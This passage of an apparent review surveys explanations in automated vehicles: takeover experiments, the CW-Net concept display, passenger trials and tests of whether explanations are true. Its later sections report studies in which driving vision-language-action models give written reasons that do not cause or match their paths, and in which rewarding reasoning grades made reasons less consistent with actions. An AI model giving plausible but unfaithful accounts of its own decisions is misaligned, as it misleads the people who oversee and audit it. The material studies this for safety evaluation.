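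One group of 15 heard only "Take over!" A second group also heard the trigger, as in "Sharp curve, take over!" The third group heard the trigger too, and after they switched the automation back on, the car explained why they had needed to take over. For a curve, it said that it had difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when the radius was below 230 metres. This explanation lasted 10 seconds, but by then the driver was no longer handling an emergency.

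On the fourteenth drive, the automation switched off without warning as the car approached a sharp curve in clear weather. The car would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later unless the driver acted.

| Result | Request alone | Request with trigger | Trigger, then reason afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took over before the automation switched off | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Crashed | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
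| Median score on a test of the car's limits, out of 13 | 9 | 12 | 13 |

The people who heard reasons also took over earlier than those who heard only the request (*g* = 1.38). Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups. These results are unusually direct evidence that explanations can prevent crashes, at least in a simulator, and they support giving drivers the details when there is time. They also show the weakness of relying on a manual, since everyone had read one and 7 of the 15 people who heard only requests still crashed.

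The groups were small, however. If hearing the reason made no difference, chance would still produce, about 8% of the time, a gap in crashes at least this large between people who heard only the trigger and people who also heard the reason. It is also unclear which part of the explanation helped. The message repeated the 230-metre limit, and road signs in the simulator showed how sharp each curve was, so people may have learned to compare the two numbers without thinking about why the car had difficulty. Knowing the limit may be enough for safety. A study could test this by telling another group the limit but not the reason.

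Training can help too. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Payre and colleagues in which trained drivers reacted faster in emergencies and their trust better matched the system's abilities. But Matsuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers soon forgot what they had learned about a car's limits. Repeating the lesson after each handover is meant to prevent this.

Designers can also show people how uncertain the system is. Two 2013 studies cited by Du and colleagues found that this improved drivers' situation awareness and their knowledge of the car's limits, though it also increased trust. Designers can try to keep people involved by having the system ask permission before each action. In Du and colleagues' experiment, this did not raise trust ratings, and participants thought the car that asked was less intelligent. The car made no mistakes, so the experiment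 could not show whether asking permission would have helped participants catch more of them.

### How far experiments have tested the level of autonomy

The analyses of autonomy levels predict that people need different explanations when they supervise, take over or ride along. A direct test would present the same events and messages to people in different roles. Most of the experiments examine only one role, so differences between roles have to be inferred by comparing studies with different tasks. In the comparison below, a dash means no reported result.

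| Experiment | Regime | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload | Trust or acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | Supervised | Best with action and reason, on one measure of six | – | – | Higher with a reason |
| Mercado and colleagues | Supervised | Better with more detail | – | No increase | Higher with more detail |
| *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces* | Handover | Steadier but no faster | – | – | Higher |
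| Matsuo and colleagues | Handover | Fewer crashes without a warning | – | No difference | – |
| Du and colleagues | Full | – | – | No difference | Higher with advance explanations |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Full, on video | – | – | – | Lower with false explanations |

The two experiments on full autonomy have no performance results, so the prediction that a passenger mainly needs help with decisions, such as whether to get out of a stopped car, remains untested. Researchers could test it by stopping a simulated taxi on a motorway and counting how many passengers open the door.

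Du and colleagues came closest to varying autonomy directly. They compared two drives in which the car gave an explanation equally far in advance, but needed permission to act in only one of them. Passengers gave higher trust ratings to the car that acted by itself, but this difference disappeared when they ranked the drives by trust. The experiment tested a small change in control within a Level 4 car, and the events also differed between drives.

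In 2016 Koo and colleagues found that advance explanations reduced anxiety in people driving a car with automatic emergency braking. Du and colleagues found no such effect in their Level 4 car and suggested that the passengers had less to worry about because they were not driving. That is plausible, but the events being explained may also account for the difference, since people in the 2016 study faced impending collisions, while some of Du and colleagues' passengers were only hearing about a new route.

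Wright and colleagues' comparison of messages provides some direct support for the advice to keep explanations short during a handover. The claim that supervisors with more time can use more detail rests mainly on comparing results for vehicle operators with those for drivers. Researchers could test this claim directly by giving the same operators the same recommendations with either 5 or 60 seconds to decide, and checking whether the most useful amount of detail changes.

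### Danger, boredom and habit

Simulators allow researchers to repeat dangerous events exactly. According to *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), some studies have found comparable results in real vehicles and in simulators that move, but people may underestimate speed in a virtual environment. A driver who underestimates the car's speed may feel there is time to listen to the whole explanation.

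With no real danger, some people may take risks that they would avoid on the road, while others may be more careful than usual because a researcher is watching. Online videos are further from real driving, since viewers cannot prevent anything that happens and can choose "Take control myself" on a questionnaire without having to find the pedals or check the mirror.

Experiments are also too eventful to reproduce boredom. Matsuo and colleagues' participants received takeover requests in 8 of their first 13 drives and had no other required activity. The owner of a Level 3 car might go weeks without a request and be halfway through a film when one comes. The people who took over without a warning in the simulator had good reason to expect that something would go wrong.

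Habits take even longer to develop. Koo and colleagues' students drove the test course for about half an hour, and Matsuo and colleagues' participants spent two hours in the laboratory. An explanation that seems helpful the eighth time might be easy to ignore after hundreds of repetitions. Drivers might also learn the car's limits well enough that they no longer need to hear the reasons, or they might trust it more after every uneventful trip. In a review cited by Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, Kettle and Lee call for research on the long-term effects of augmented-reality displays in cars. Researchers also need to study spoken explanations this way, following the same drivers for several months.

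## Trials on real vehicles

In a simulator, researchers decide in advance why the car brakes, so they can always write a true explanation. Even the engineers may not know why a real self-driving car brakes. Trials on real vehicles can therefore test whether the car itself can give the correct reason, an ability that researchers assumed in the simulator experiments.

The most relevant trial involved CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), a method that Eoin Kenny, Momchil Tomov, Julie Shah and colleagues at MIT and the driverless-taxi company Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026. They installed it in a Motional robotaxi and tested it on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net's explanations helped the driver predict what the car would do in surprising situations.

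### How CW-Net works

CW-Net explains the planner, the software that decides where the car should go next. The planner in these tests was a neural network that scored a set of possible paths and chose the best. Its last layer turned a long list of internal numbers into a score for each path. Those numbers are unlabelled, so an engineer could not work out from them why the planner chose a particular path.

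CW-Net changes the end of this process:

1. A concept classifier replaces the planner's last layer. It turns the unnamed numbers into ratings for concepts that people recognise, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle".
2. A new reward layer scores the trajectories using only the concept ratings. It has no access to the unnamed numbers.
3. The planner chooses the trajectory with the best score, and a display shows the concept ratings to the driver in real time.

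Suppose the reward layer simply multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. With invented numbers, a choice between two trajectories might look like this:

| Concept and weight | Carry on | Slow down and stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle (−5) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Close to cyclist (−8) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Making progress (+4) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Score | −1.7 | −0.5 |

The planner chooses to stop because of the stopped vehicle. If the stopped-vehicle rating for carrying on were 0.1 instead of 0.9, carrying on would score 2.3 and the planner would choose it. The cyclist rating lowers both scores by 0.8, so it cannot have affected the choice, even if a cyclist is standing in front of the car.

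This is why the researchers call the explanations causally faithful: the concept ratings are the planner's only grounds for choosing.

The researchers trained the classifier on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained CW-Net to copy the original planner's choices, because a planner that has to work through a short list of concepts might drive worse. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports a difference in driving capability of less than 1% between CW-Net and leading driving algorithms. That is reassuring about ordinary driving, but an average can hide a change in rare, dangerous situations. The explanations also describe the planner with CW-Net inside it. If a company tested with CW-Net and removed it before carrying passengers, the explanations might not describe the planner in service.

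The classifier also makes many mistakes about the road. An earlier version of the work reported an accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% (the share of its detections that are real) and a recall of 77% (the share of real cases that it finds). If a concept applied in 100 scenes, a classifier with these figures would detect it in 77, but would also report it in about 258 scenes where it did not apply. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published validation results also contain classification errors.

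A wrong concept rating can still be a faithful explanation of why the planner stopped. A safety driver can use it, because a mismatch with the view through the windscreen suggests that something is wrong. But a remote operator who can't see the road might send someone to look for a vehicle that doesn't exist.

### Three stops on the test track

In one test, the car stopped at a pick-up zone. The concept ratings showed that it was stopping for nearby vehicles, although the zone looked like the reason. The difference matters for predicting what the car will do, because a car that stops for nearby vehicles might drive straight through an empty pick-up zone.

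In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car stopped again after the researchers removed it. The display had been showing "approaching stopped vehicle" although there was no vehicle ahead. This concept rating gave the engineers a possible cause to investigate, which removing the cone had not done. Tomov attributes the mistake to the planner's training data.

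In the third test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver reasonably assumed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. But the rating for "close to cyclist" was low, so the driver became more cautious around the cyclist. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing trajectories that would have led to a collision, and that a rule-based backup system had overridden it and braked.

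Accounts of the cause differ slightly. MIT News writes that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". The Rundown, citing the paper, reports that the car's perception system did detect the cyclist but that the experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. The difference matters to an engineer, who would otherwise start by checking the cameras. The driver could tell from the low rating that something was wrong, but the researchers had to investigate further to find out what had stopped the car.

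### A true explanation of the wrong component

In the cyclist test, the car braked because the backup cancelled the decision of the planner, which had not decided to brake. A passenger who looked at the display for the reason would have found only the ratings behind the cancelled decision. Tomov's statement that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it" is therefore true when the planner decides to brake, but not every time the car brakes.

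Three components contributed to that stop, and each could have supplied a true statement about itself:

| Component | What it did | A true statement about it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception system | Detected the cyclist | "Cyclist ahead" |
| Planner | Chose a dangerous path | "Low rating for 'close to cyclist'" |
| Backup system | Overruled the planner and braked | "Emergency braking: planned path unsafe" |

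The explanation "Cyclist ahead" would have confirmed the driver's mistaken belief that the planner was handling cyclists. The planner's rating corrected that belief but did not explain the braking. The backup system's message would have explained the braking, but not that the planner did not take cyclists into account in general. A good explanation of the whole car would combine this information: "The car detected a cyclist, but the planner did not take the cyclist into account. The backup system braked to avoid a collision."

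To produce that message, the car needs a record of which component was in control at each moment and which commands it overruled. Omeiza and colleagues' warning about explaining only a single neural network applies here, even though the explanation is faithful by design. The stop is also weaker evidence for the certifier than it first appears, because it relied on the last layer of protection. A log of such stops for cyclists would look like evidence that the planner works, even though the last layer had to step in every time.

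CW-Net had an advantage in this test because "close to cyclist" was already on its list of concepts. If a planner reacted to wet manhole covers but had no concept for them, the display would have to show one of its other concepts, perhaps a stopped vehicle. The display would be faithful to the planner's choice but would not show that the manhole covers had caused it.

### Whether people predicted the car better

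The track tests are demonstrations with few situations, so the researchers also ran online studies. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, using answers from 99 people who passed attention checks. This is fairer than a comparison with an empty screen, because both displays give people something extra to look at. The Rundown reports that people predicted behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events.

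These studies used recordings from Las Vegas, which can make the road test sound larger than it was. For the study of 99 people, a human drove the car during the recordings. The evidence that explanations helped someone in a car that was driving itself comes from the private track.

The person in that car was also unusual, because safety drivers are trained and paid to watch for mistakes, while a car's owner may be thinking about something else. Even so, according to the researchers' project page, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a display for ordinary cars would have to avoid distracting people. The page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested on one type of planner. Tomov adds that it was an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. This made it a good subject for a demonstration, but a mature planner may fail in subtler ways that are harder to identify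 from a list of concepts.

For now, the method looks most useful to safety drivers and engineers, because they can stop the car, move the cone and try again. If a concept is wrong, they lose only an afternoon.

### Passengers on public roads

Other researchers have taken ordinary passengers onto public roads, usually in cars that only appear to drive themselves. In these "Wizard of Oz" studies, a hidden human, the "wizard", drives while the passenger believes a computer is in control. Kim and colleagues cite a comparison by Pai and co-workers, who found no significant difference in how people perceived a car driven by real automation and one driven by a wizard.

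*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested displays in real vehicles using mixed reality, which adds computer graphics to the passenger's view. It compared showing what the vehicle detected, what it was paying attention to, and both together, either constantly or only when the traffic was risky. Showing what the vehicle detected improved perceived usability, trust, safety and situation awareness without adding mental effort, even though it gave no reasons. Limiting explanations to risky moments helped mainly when passengers had too much information.

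*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, a 2024 paper on explanations in autonomous vehicles, describes this as a wizard study, meaning that a person made the driving decisions. This makes the study safe to run, but the display could not give the real cause of the driving. The study can therefore show how passengers respond to a display, but not whether they would learn to predict an actual machine from it.

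The cyclist test is a reason to be cautious about the result. A perception display in the Motional car would have outlined the cyclist just before the car stopped, and would probably have made a passenger more confident while the planner was choosing a collision course. Increased trust in response to such a display is therefore little evidence that the car uses what it detects.

In a later study by the same group, *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 29 passengers rode a 14.8-kilometre route of city streets and faster roads in South Korea, behind a half-mirrored partition that hid the driver. They could read, eat or use their phones. Whenever they wanted to know more about what the car was doing, they said "now" and described the explanation they needed.

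Passengers made 4.5 requests on average in a ride of about half an hour, but the number varied widely. Two people made none, while four made more than ten, and one of them made 19. Longer rides did not lead to more requests. A fixed schedule of explanations would therefore annoy some passengers and give others fewer explanations than they want.

About half the requests (50.7%) were only for what the car was doing, and the rest were for the action and the reason. Nobody wanted a reason without the action. The most common subjects were:

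| Action that passengers asked about | Share of requests about actions |
|---|---|
| Stopping | 30% |
| Slowing down | 23% |
| Turning | 17% |
| Changing lanes | 14% |
| Starting | 7% |
| Accelerating | 5% |

Passengers often wanted to know why the car had stopped or changed speed, and the reason was usually a traffic light or the traffic ahead. They seldom wanted a reason for a turn or a lane change. This suggests that a driverless taxi should announce its turns and give reasons for its stops.

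These requests concern more mundane events than the near-crashes and emergencies that stood out in Shen and colleagues' study of driving videos. An ordinary ride includes many red lights but rarely a near-crash, so Kim and colleagues could not find out what passengers would ask in an emergency. They also told participants to ask, and two experimenters sat in the back writing down the answers. A passenger alone in a taxi might not ask about a puzzling stop.

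Passengers asked for explanations most often while they were relaxing or looking out of the window, and less often while reading or using a phone. People seem to want explanations when they notice something that puzzles them. Passengers absorbed in something else may know less about what is happening, which could matter if they suddenly have to get out of the car.

Kim and colleagues then trained neural networks to detect these moments from the car's movements and from a wristband that measured pulse and skin conductance. Passengers wanted no explanation most of the time, so a program that always answered "no explanation needed" would have been right about 95% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to moments with and without a request, so such a program would score 50%. Their best network scored 86%, and 84% without the wristband, so a car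 might manage with the sensors it already has. However, the researchers divided the data by request, which is a weaker test than dividing it by passenger, and the network could do worse with passengers who were not in its training data.

Post-drive interviews can add to such records. *Explainability in Automated Driving* describes field observations in instrumented vehicles, where researchers used video, notes and interviews to work out when people look for explanations and how they take them in.

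### A shuttle that really drives itself

Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, ran a trial on a working Level 4 shuttle in German traffic, with the legally required safety operator. Thirty-six passengers rode the same route through a 30 km/h zone for about eight minutes. Half could see a display of the shuttle's driving data.

Passengers with the display found the shuttle easier to use, enjoyed the ride more and felt more in control. The other ratings, including trust, perceived safety and transparency, did not differ significantly. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the display helped passengers understand the shuttle's actions, but the transparency ratings do not clearly support this. They also did not test whether passengers could predict what the shuttle would do next.

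This result is less favourable than the one from *What and When to Explain?*, where trust and perceived safety both rose. The studies differed in many ways, including the vehicle and the display, and passengers on a slow shuttle with an operator on board may have felt little fear to begin with. The shuttle trial was also small, with 18 people in each group. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a very large difference (*d* close to 1), but it could easily miss a moderate effect on trust.

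Passengers with the display felt more in control, although they had no more control than the others. This feeling may be a harmless comfort to an anxious passenger, but it may also make passengers slower to look for the emergency button.

A questionnaire after the ride also cannot show which moment caused a rating. Schneider and colleagues later built a phone app that lets passengers record how they feel during the ride, on scales from negative to positive, calm to excited, and powerless to in control. The app sends each answer to the vehicle, which stores it alongside its own data. Researchers could use the app to compare passengers' feelings just before and after an explanation of a particular stop.

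In another of their studies, six people rode the shuttle on a campus while a cyclist and a car overtook it. The researchers made sure there was never a chance of collision. Such precautions are necessary, but they mean that trials with the public mostly cover the situations in which explanations matter least for safety.

### Counting interventions instead of crashes

These trials covered too little distance to show whether explanations prevent crashes on the road. Work on remote driving suggests a more practical measure, which is how often a safety driver intervenes. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) covers 14,292 kilometres driven remotely in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. The remote drivers were in training, and a safety driver in the car could overrule them by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel.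 Safety drivers did so 183 times, or about once every 78 kilometres.

The study did not test explanations, but its figures can be used to estimate what such a test would need. If remote drivers covered half of the 14,292 kilometres with an explanatory display and half without, and the display reduced interventions by a third, the expected number of interventions would be about 61 with the display and 92 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time, if the interventions were independent of each other. Crashes are much rarer. At an assumed rate of one per million kilometres, the expected number over the full distance would be 0.014.

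Interventions are harder to interpret when a safety driver supervises the automation itself. In the cyclist test, the explanation gave the driver a reason to slow down or take over sooner, so a useful display might increase the number of interventions. A researcher who only counted them would conclude that the display had made things worse. Researchers would have to replay each event and work out what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

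## Tests of whether an explanation is true

A passenger can judge whether an explanation was clear, but cannot tell from the back seat whether it was true. Engineers can often find out, because they can replay a decision with one thing altered. They have three main tests:

- In a removal test, they change or remove the stated cause and see whether the decision changes.
- In a randomisation test, they scramble what the model has learned and see whether the explanation changes.
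- In a consistency check, they compare the stated reason with what the system did.

### The taxi's stop, replayed

Suppose a lorry was just visible in the distance when the taxi stopped for the tree's shadow, and the passenger's screen read "Slowing for traffic ahead". The engineers also have a heat map, which highlights the parts of the camera image that supposedly mattered most to the pedestrian detector. It highlights the shadow. They edit the recorded frames and run them through the software again. With invented scores and a braking threshold of 0.40, the results might be:

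| Frames replayed | Pedestrian score | Does the taxi brake? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.43 | Yes |
| Lorry erased | 0.43 | Yes |
| Shadow erased | 0.05 | No |
| Patch of plain road repainted | 0.42 | Yes |
| Shadow added to a different empty road | 0.41 | Yes |

The vehicle still brakes when the lorry is erased, so the message to the passenger was false. Erasing the shadow prevents the braking, so the heat map highlighted the right place. The repainted patch is a control, because clumsy editing alone could cause detection errors. The last result suggests the fault is not limited to one street.

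Removing one thing at a time can mislead engineers. If a plastic bag had been lying beside the shadow, and each alone scored above 0.40, the taxi would still have braked when the engineers erased either one. They would have had to erase both to discover that either was enough to make the taxi brake.

A removal test also shows only what affected the system's behaviour on that occasion. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active causes, such as a green light that lets a car proceed, from dormant ones, such as a pedestrian standing by the crossing. Removing that pedestrian from the scene might not change the car's path. To learn whether the car would react if the pedestrian stepped out, engineers have to move the pedestrian into the road.

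In a randomisation test, the engineers replace the numbers the detector learned in training with random ones. The detector no longer recognises anything, so a heat map that depends on the detector should look very different. If the map still highlights the shadow, it probably depends on the shadow's sharp edges and not on the detector.

A consistency check is the easiest test, because nobody has to rerun the software, but it is also the weakest. It might flag the passenger's message, because an emergency stop from 50 kilometres an hour does not fit the word "slowing", but it would pass the equally false message "Stopping for traffic ahead".

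### Attribution methods and their best-known failure

Researchers apply attribution methods, such as KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT, to a finished model. For images, the result is often a heat map like the taxi's.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned numbers in trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, kept producing much the same maps after the upper layers had become random. Some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using the classifier. Other methods, including the original GradCAM, passed. A person could not have told from the maps which methods had failed, because an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird".

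Randomisation became a standard check, but in 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative maps can score very well on it. A map of random noise changes completely whenever the model changes, so it looks sensitive to the model while explaining nothing. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence for a method, though failing it is good evidence against one.

Even a method that passes these tests gives an approximation, and small errors matter most near a threshold. If a simplified copy of the taxi's detector were wrong by 0.04, it could give the shadow a score of 0.39 and predict that the taxi would not brake. A copy that matches the detector in 99 frames out of 100 could still be wrong about the frame that caused the collision.

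### Driving models that put their reasons into words

Some newer driving systems, such as Wayve's LINGO-2 and NVIDIA's Alpamayo, are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce both a written reason and a planned path. For example, Alpamayo 1.5 might output a path for the next 6.4 seconds, along with the reason that it is moving slightly left to leave more room for construction cones. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation of why* (2026) presents these reasons as a way to enable "transparency and safety auditing".

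This claim comes from a developer, and several groups tested it in 2026. They used models they could download and run themselves, which included Alpamayo but not LINGO-2.

The text a model writes to explain its driving may not cause the driving. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some models produce text and path from the same visual information, without the path depending on the text. Developers have a practical reason to design models this way, because writing the text takes time. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports that in tests of an earlier Alpamayo model, writing the reason took 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for each decision. Alpamayo's path planner receives both the text and the camera information, so it could plan a path without using the text.

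Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, ran a consistency check on 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, chosen to cover a wide variety of scenes. They first judged the reasons without looking at the paths. A third were unreliable, usually because they described something the cameras did not show, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Such a reason is wrong about the road but could still be the true cause of the car's behaviour, as the nonexistent pedestrian was for the taxi.

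Among the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the path, so only 74 of the 150 outputs, about half, had both a reliable reason and a matching path. The mismatches were also a useful warning, since 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. Yu and colleagues suggest monitoring for mismatches while the car drives, although their automatic monitors raised many false alarms.

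In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where a driving model wrote that it would move left or right. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 cases, which is no better than chance. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202.

The Alpamayo figure may make the system look worse than it is. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, so a car that edged left within its lane on a right-hand bend could count as going right. Yu and colleagues found that automatic judges did better when given the path's position relative to the lane. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were full turns and so easier to match.

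### Changing the words

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) explains why a vehicle's path can match the model's written explanation without being caused by it. A model whose explanation determines its path will always pass a check that the two are consistent, but so will a model that plans its path first and then describes it well. If the explanation does determine the path, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" must produce a right turn, and the camera information must have no other route by which to restore the original plan.

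*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested whether chatbots relied on their written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, two methods adapted from work by Lanham and colleagues. If a chatbot gives the same answer anyway, it probably wasn't relying on the reasoning.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to driving models in a simulator. As a control, they removed a model's own text and put it back unchanged, which made no difference to the path. They then gave Alpamayo 1.5 invented reasons to brake on an empty road. When the text described a car ahead, the vehicle travelled about 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have.

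Another model, ORION, passed the consistency check more reliably than Alpamayo but failed this test, because the text affected its driving regardless of what the text meant. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it a text that had previously accompanied braking, the planned path became shorter at 82% of steps. The path also became shorter at 81% of steps when they shuffled the words into nonsense, and at 90% when they replaced the whole text with the word "depicts", repeated.

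Manalu and colleagues used recordings of real driving and a stricter measure. Any change in wording might disturb a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase from the effect of a change in meaning. For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path on average 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres it moved when they blanked the cameras.

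| Model and study | Does the path match the text? | Does the text's meaning affect the path? |
|---|---|---|
| ORION, Nguyen and colleagues | In 74–100% of cases, depending on the scenario | No |
| AutoVLA, Manalu and colleagues | 187 of 202 | Slightly, but deleting the text has more effect |
| Alpamayo 1.5, Nguyen and colleagues | In 13–100% of cases, depending on the scenario | Yes, strongly |
| Alpamayo 1.5, Manalu and colleagues | 71 of 155 | Yes, moderately |
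| Alpamayo 1.5, Yu and colleagues | 74 of 100 | Not tested |
| Alpamayo 1.5, Chembu and colleagues | Not tested | No, in a single scene |

The models whose paths best matched their text depended least on the text's meaning. A company that reported only a consistency score could make ORION look like the model with the more truthful explanations.

The three results on Alpamayo's text came from different conditions, which may explain why they seem to conflict. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues expect that the simulator's unfamiliar images exaggerated the text's influence. On an empty road, the cameras also capture little that could contradict a false reason. In Chembu and colleagues' scene the text had no effect, but one scene cannot show how often that happens. Most likely, the text has some influence on Alpamayo's driving and the cameras usually have more.

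Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the images, using software that erases an object's shadow and reflections as well. They discarded images where traces remained, such as the glow of an erased car's tail lights. The models stopped mentioning the missing object, which shows that their text depended on the scene. But the new path did not always match the new text.

A faithful explanation can cause a crash if the model writes something false and then acts on it. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 the false message that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. Without the message, it stopped every time. Even with the message, it stopped for a car blocking the lane, perhaps because the car was harder to overlook.

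### Rewarding better explanations

Training can make explanations more convincing and less true. In *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA's researchers trained a small version of the model with different rewards and measured how well its reasons matched its paths:

| Training | Quality of reasoning, out of 5 | Match between reason and path, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before rewards | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 |
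| Reward for good reasoning and for matching | 4.5 | 0.85 |

Another AI model graded the driving model's reasoning. When this grade was the only reward, the explanations got higher grades but the car followed them less often. Adding a reward for consistency between the explanations and the car's driving solved that problem. However, the figures come from NVIDIA, the developer, whose researchers rewarded the model for the same kind of consistency that they then measured. A high score after such training is weaker evidence that the explanations are true than the same score without it, because the model might have learned either to act on its reasons or only to write reasons that fit its plans.

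Foutter and colleagues compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo driving models before and after training with rewards. The paths often improved even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse. Outside driving, *RFEval* (2026) finds that similar training can make a model's reasoning less faithful, and that models can reach correct answers through unfaithful reasoning. Good driving is therefore poor evidence that the accompanying explanation is true.

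NVIDIA has since released a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* claims state-of-the-art reasoning quality and alignment for it. The new model needs the same tests because, according to NVIDIA, the part that produces the path still works from the model's internal representation.

### Questioning a decision record

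A system that chooses its plans by explicit rules can record which rule it applied and why. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell describe a nuclear inspection rover of this kind in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (October 2022). The rover patrols a store of radioactive waste, takes radiation readings at set waypoints and stays away from the steel storage drums.

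A program called a belief-desire-intention agent makes the rover's main decisions. Its beliefs are statements about the world, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Engineers write plans in advance, and the agent chooses among them based on its beliefs. An explainer also receives all the information in the rover, and stores the beliefs and the plans they triggered.

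Suppose the rover is travelling from waypoint A to waypoint B when its sensors report an obstacle, so it goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the explainer looks up the belief that triggered the change of plan and answers that there was an obstacle on the way to B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. The explainer could also show a picture of the supposed obstacle for the operator to check.

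An inspector might ask about something the rover has not done, such as why it can't go to waypoint X. The explainer then tells the agent to go to X, but without moving the rover. The agent finds no plan that it is allowed to carry out. The explainer reports that a rule blocked the trip because, on the rover's map, X is closer to a storage drum than the rover is allowed to go. An inspector could use such questions to test safety rules in a simulation before anyone connects the software to a robot.

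Engineers can apply a removal test here too. If they delete the belief about the obstacle and rerun the agent, it should choose B. If it still chooses C, the explanation left something out, perhaps a high radiation reading near B. If they write the agent in a suitable language, they can also check its decisions exhaustively against a rule, using the same code the rover would run.

However, Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the rover when they described this design. The dry run would probably require changes to existing agent software. The design also allows machine learning for tasks such as recognising objects in images. The record could then show that the rover avoided B because it believed there was an obstacle, but not why the vision software had mistaken a reflection for one. And if someone has moved a drum since the rover received its map, the answer about waypoint X would correctly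 explain the rover's decision but describe the room incorrectly.

For systems with several parts, Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* proposes giving each part its own record and explainer. The person asking would still deal with a single interface, which passes questions to the right explainer. In an invented case, a driverless car hits a pedestrian and an investigator asks why it didn't stop. The car's system answers that another car was close behind and that it could not perform an alternative manoeuvre. The investigator asks about the second reason, and further questions lead to the image software, which had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person because of the packages they were carrying.

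The car's first answer was true but incomplete. For an investigator to follow the chain further, the planner's record must refer to the information it received from the image software. The record must also describe the options the planner rejected, or the investigator must be able to rerun the planner to find out why it didn't choose one of them. Winikoff notes that a complete record could be very large, and that someone could tamper with it. Rerunning a component saves storage but requires the software version that was in the car that day.

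CW-Net's built-in concepts fall between these approaches, because the planner learns how to make decisions but can base them only on concepts that people have named.

### Who can accept an approximation

Whether an approximate explanation is acceptable depends largely on whether its recipient can check it before acting. The engineer investigating the taxi can check the heat map by erasing whatever it highlights as the cause and seeing whether the taxi still brakes. Attribution methods and written reasons can both suggest what to test.

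The remote operator has less than a minute and cannot rerun the software to test an explanation. If the system cannot determine why the taxi stopped, it should report the cause as unknown and show the video, since a plausible but wrong guess could lead the operator to send the taxi on.

The certifier might accept an approximate explanation method if the company has measured how often it is wrong, and in which conditions. An average error rate over ordinary driving would not be enough, because the method might do worst in low winter sun. The investigator needs the actual cause of one event. A method that is right 95% of the time can suggest a cause, but confirming it requires the original record and replays of the event.

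A passenger can't check an explanation, so it needs to be true, but it can leave out details. "The car braked because its camera detected a possible pedestrian" omits the score, the threshold and the six frames, but a passenger who later read the full record would find nothing that contradicted it. "Slowing for traffic ahead" is equally simple, but the record would show that it was false. Requiring a simple explanation to be consistent with the full record is a stricter standard than ISO/IEC sets for end users.

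A company can meet the stricter standard by producing every explanation from the same record and varying only the detail, as the rover's explainer could for people in different roles. It still has to choose carefully what to leave out. The passenger's message would also be true if sent to the operator, but it omits that the laser scanner and radar had found nothing. Without that fact, the operator might hold the taxi in its lane to wait for a pedestrian who wasn't there.

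## Accident investigations and disclosures to regulators

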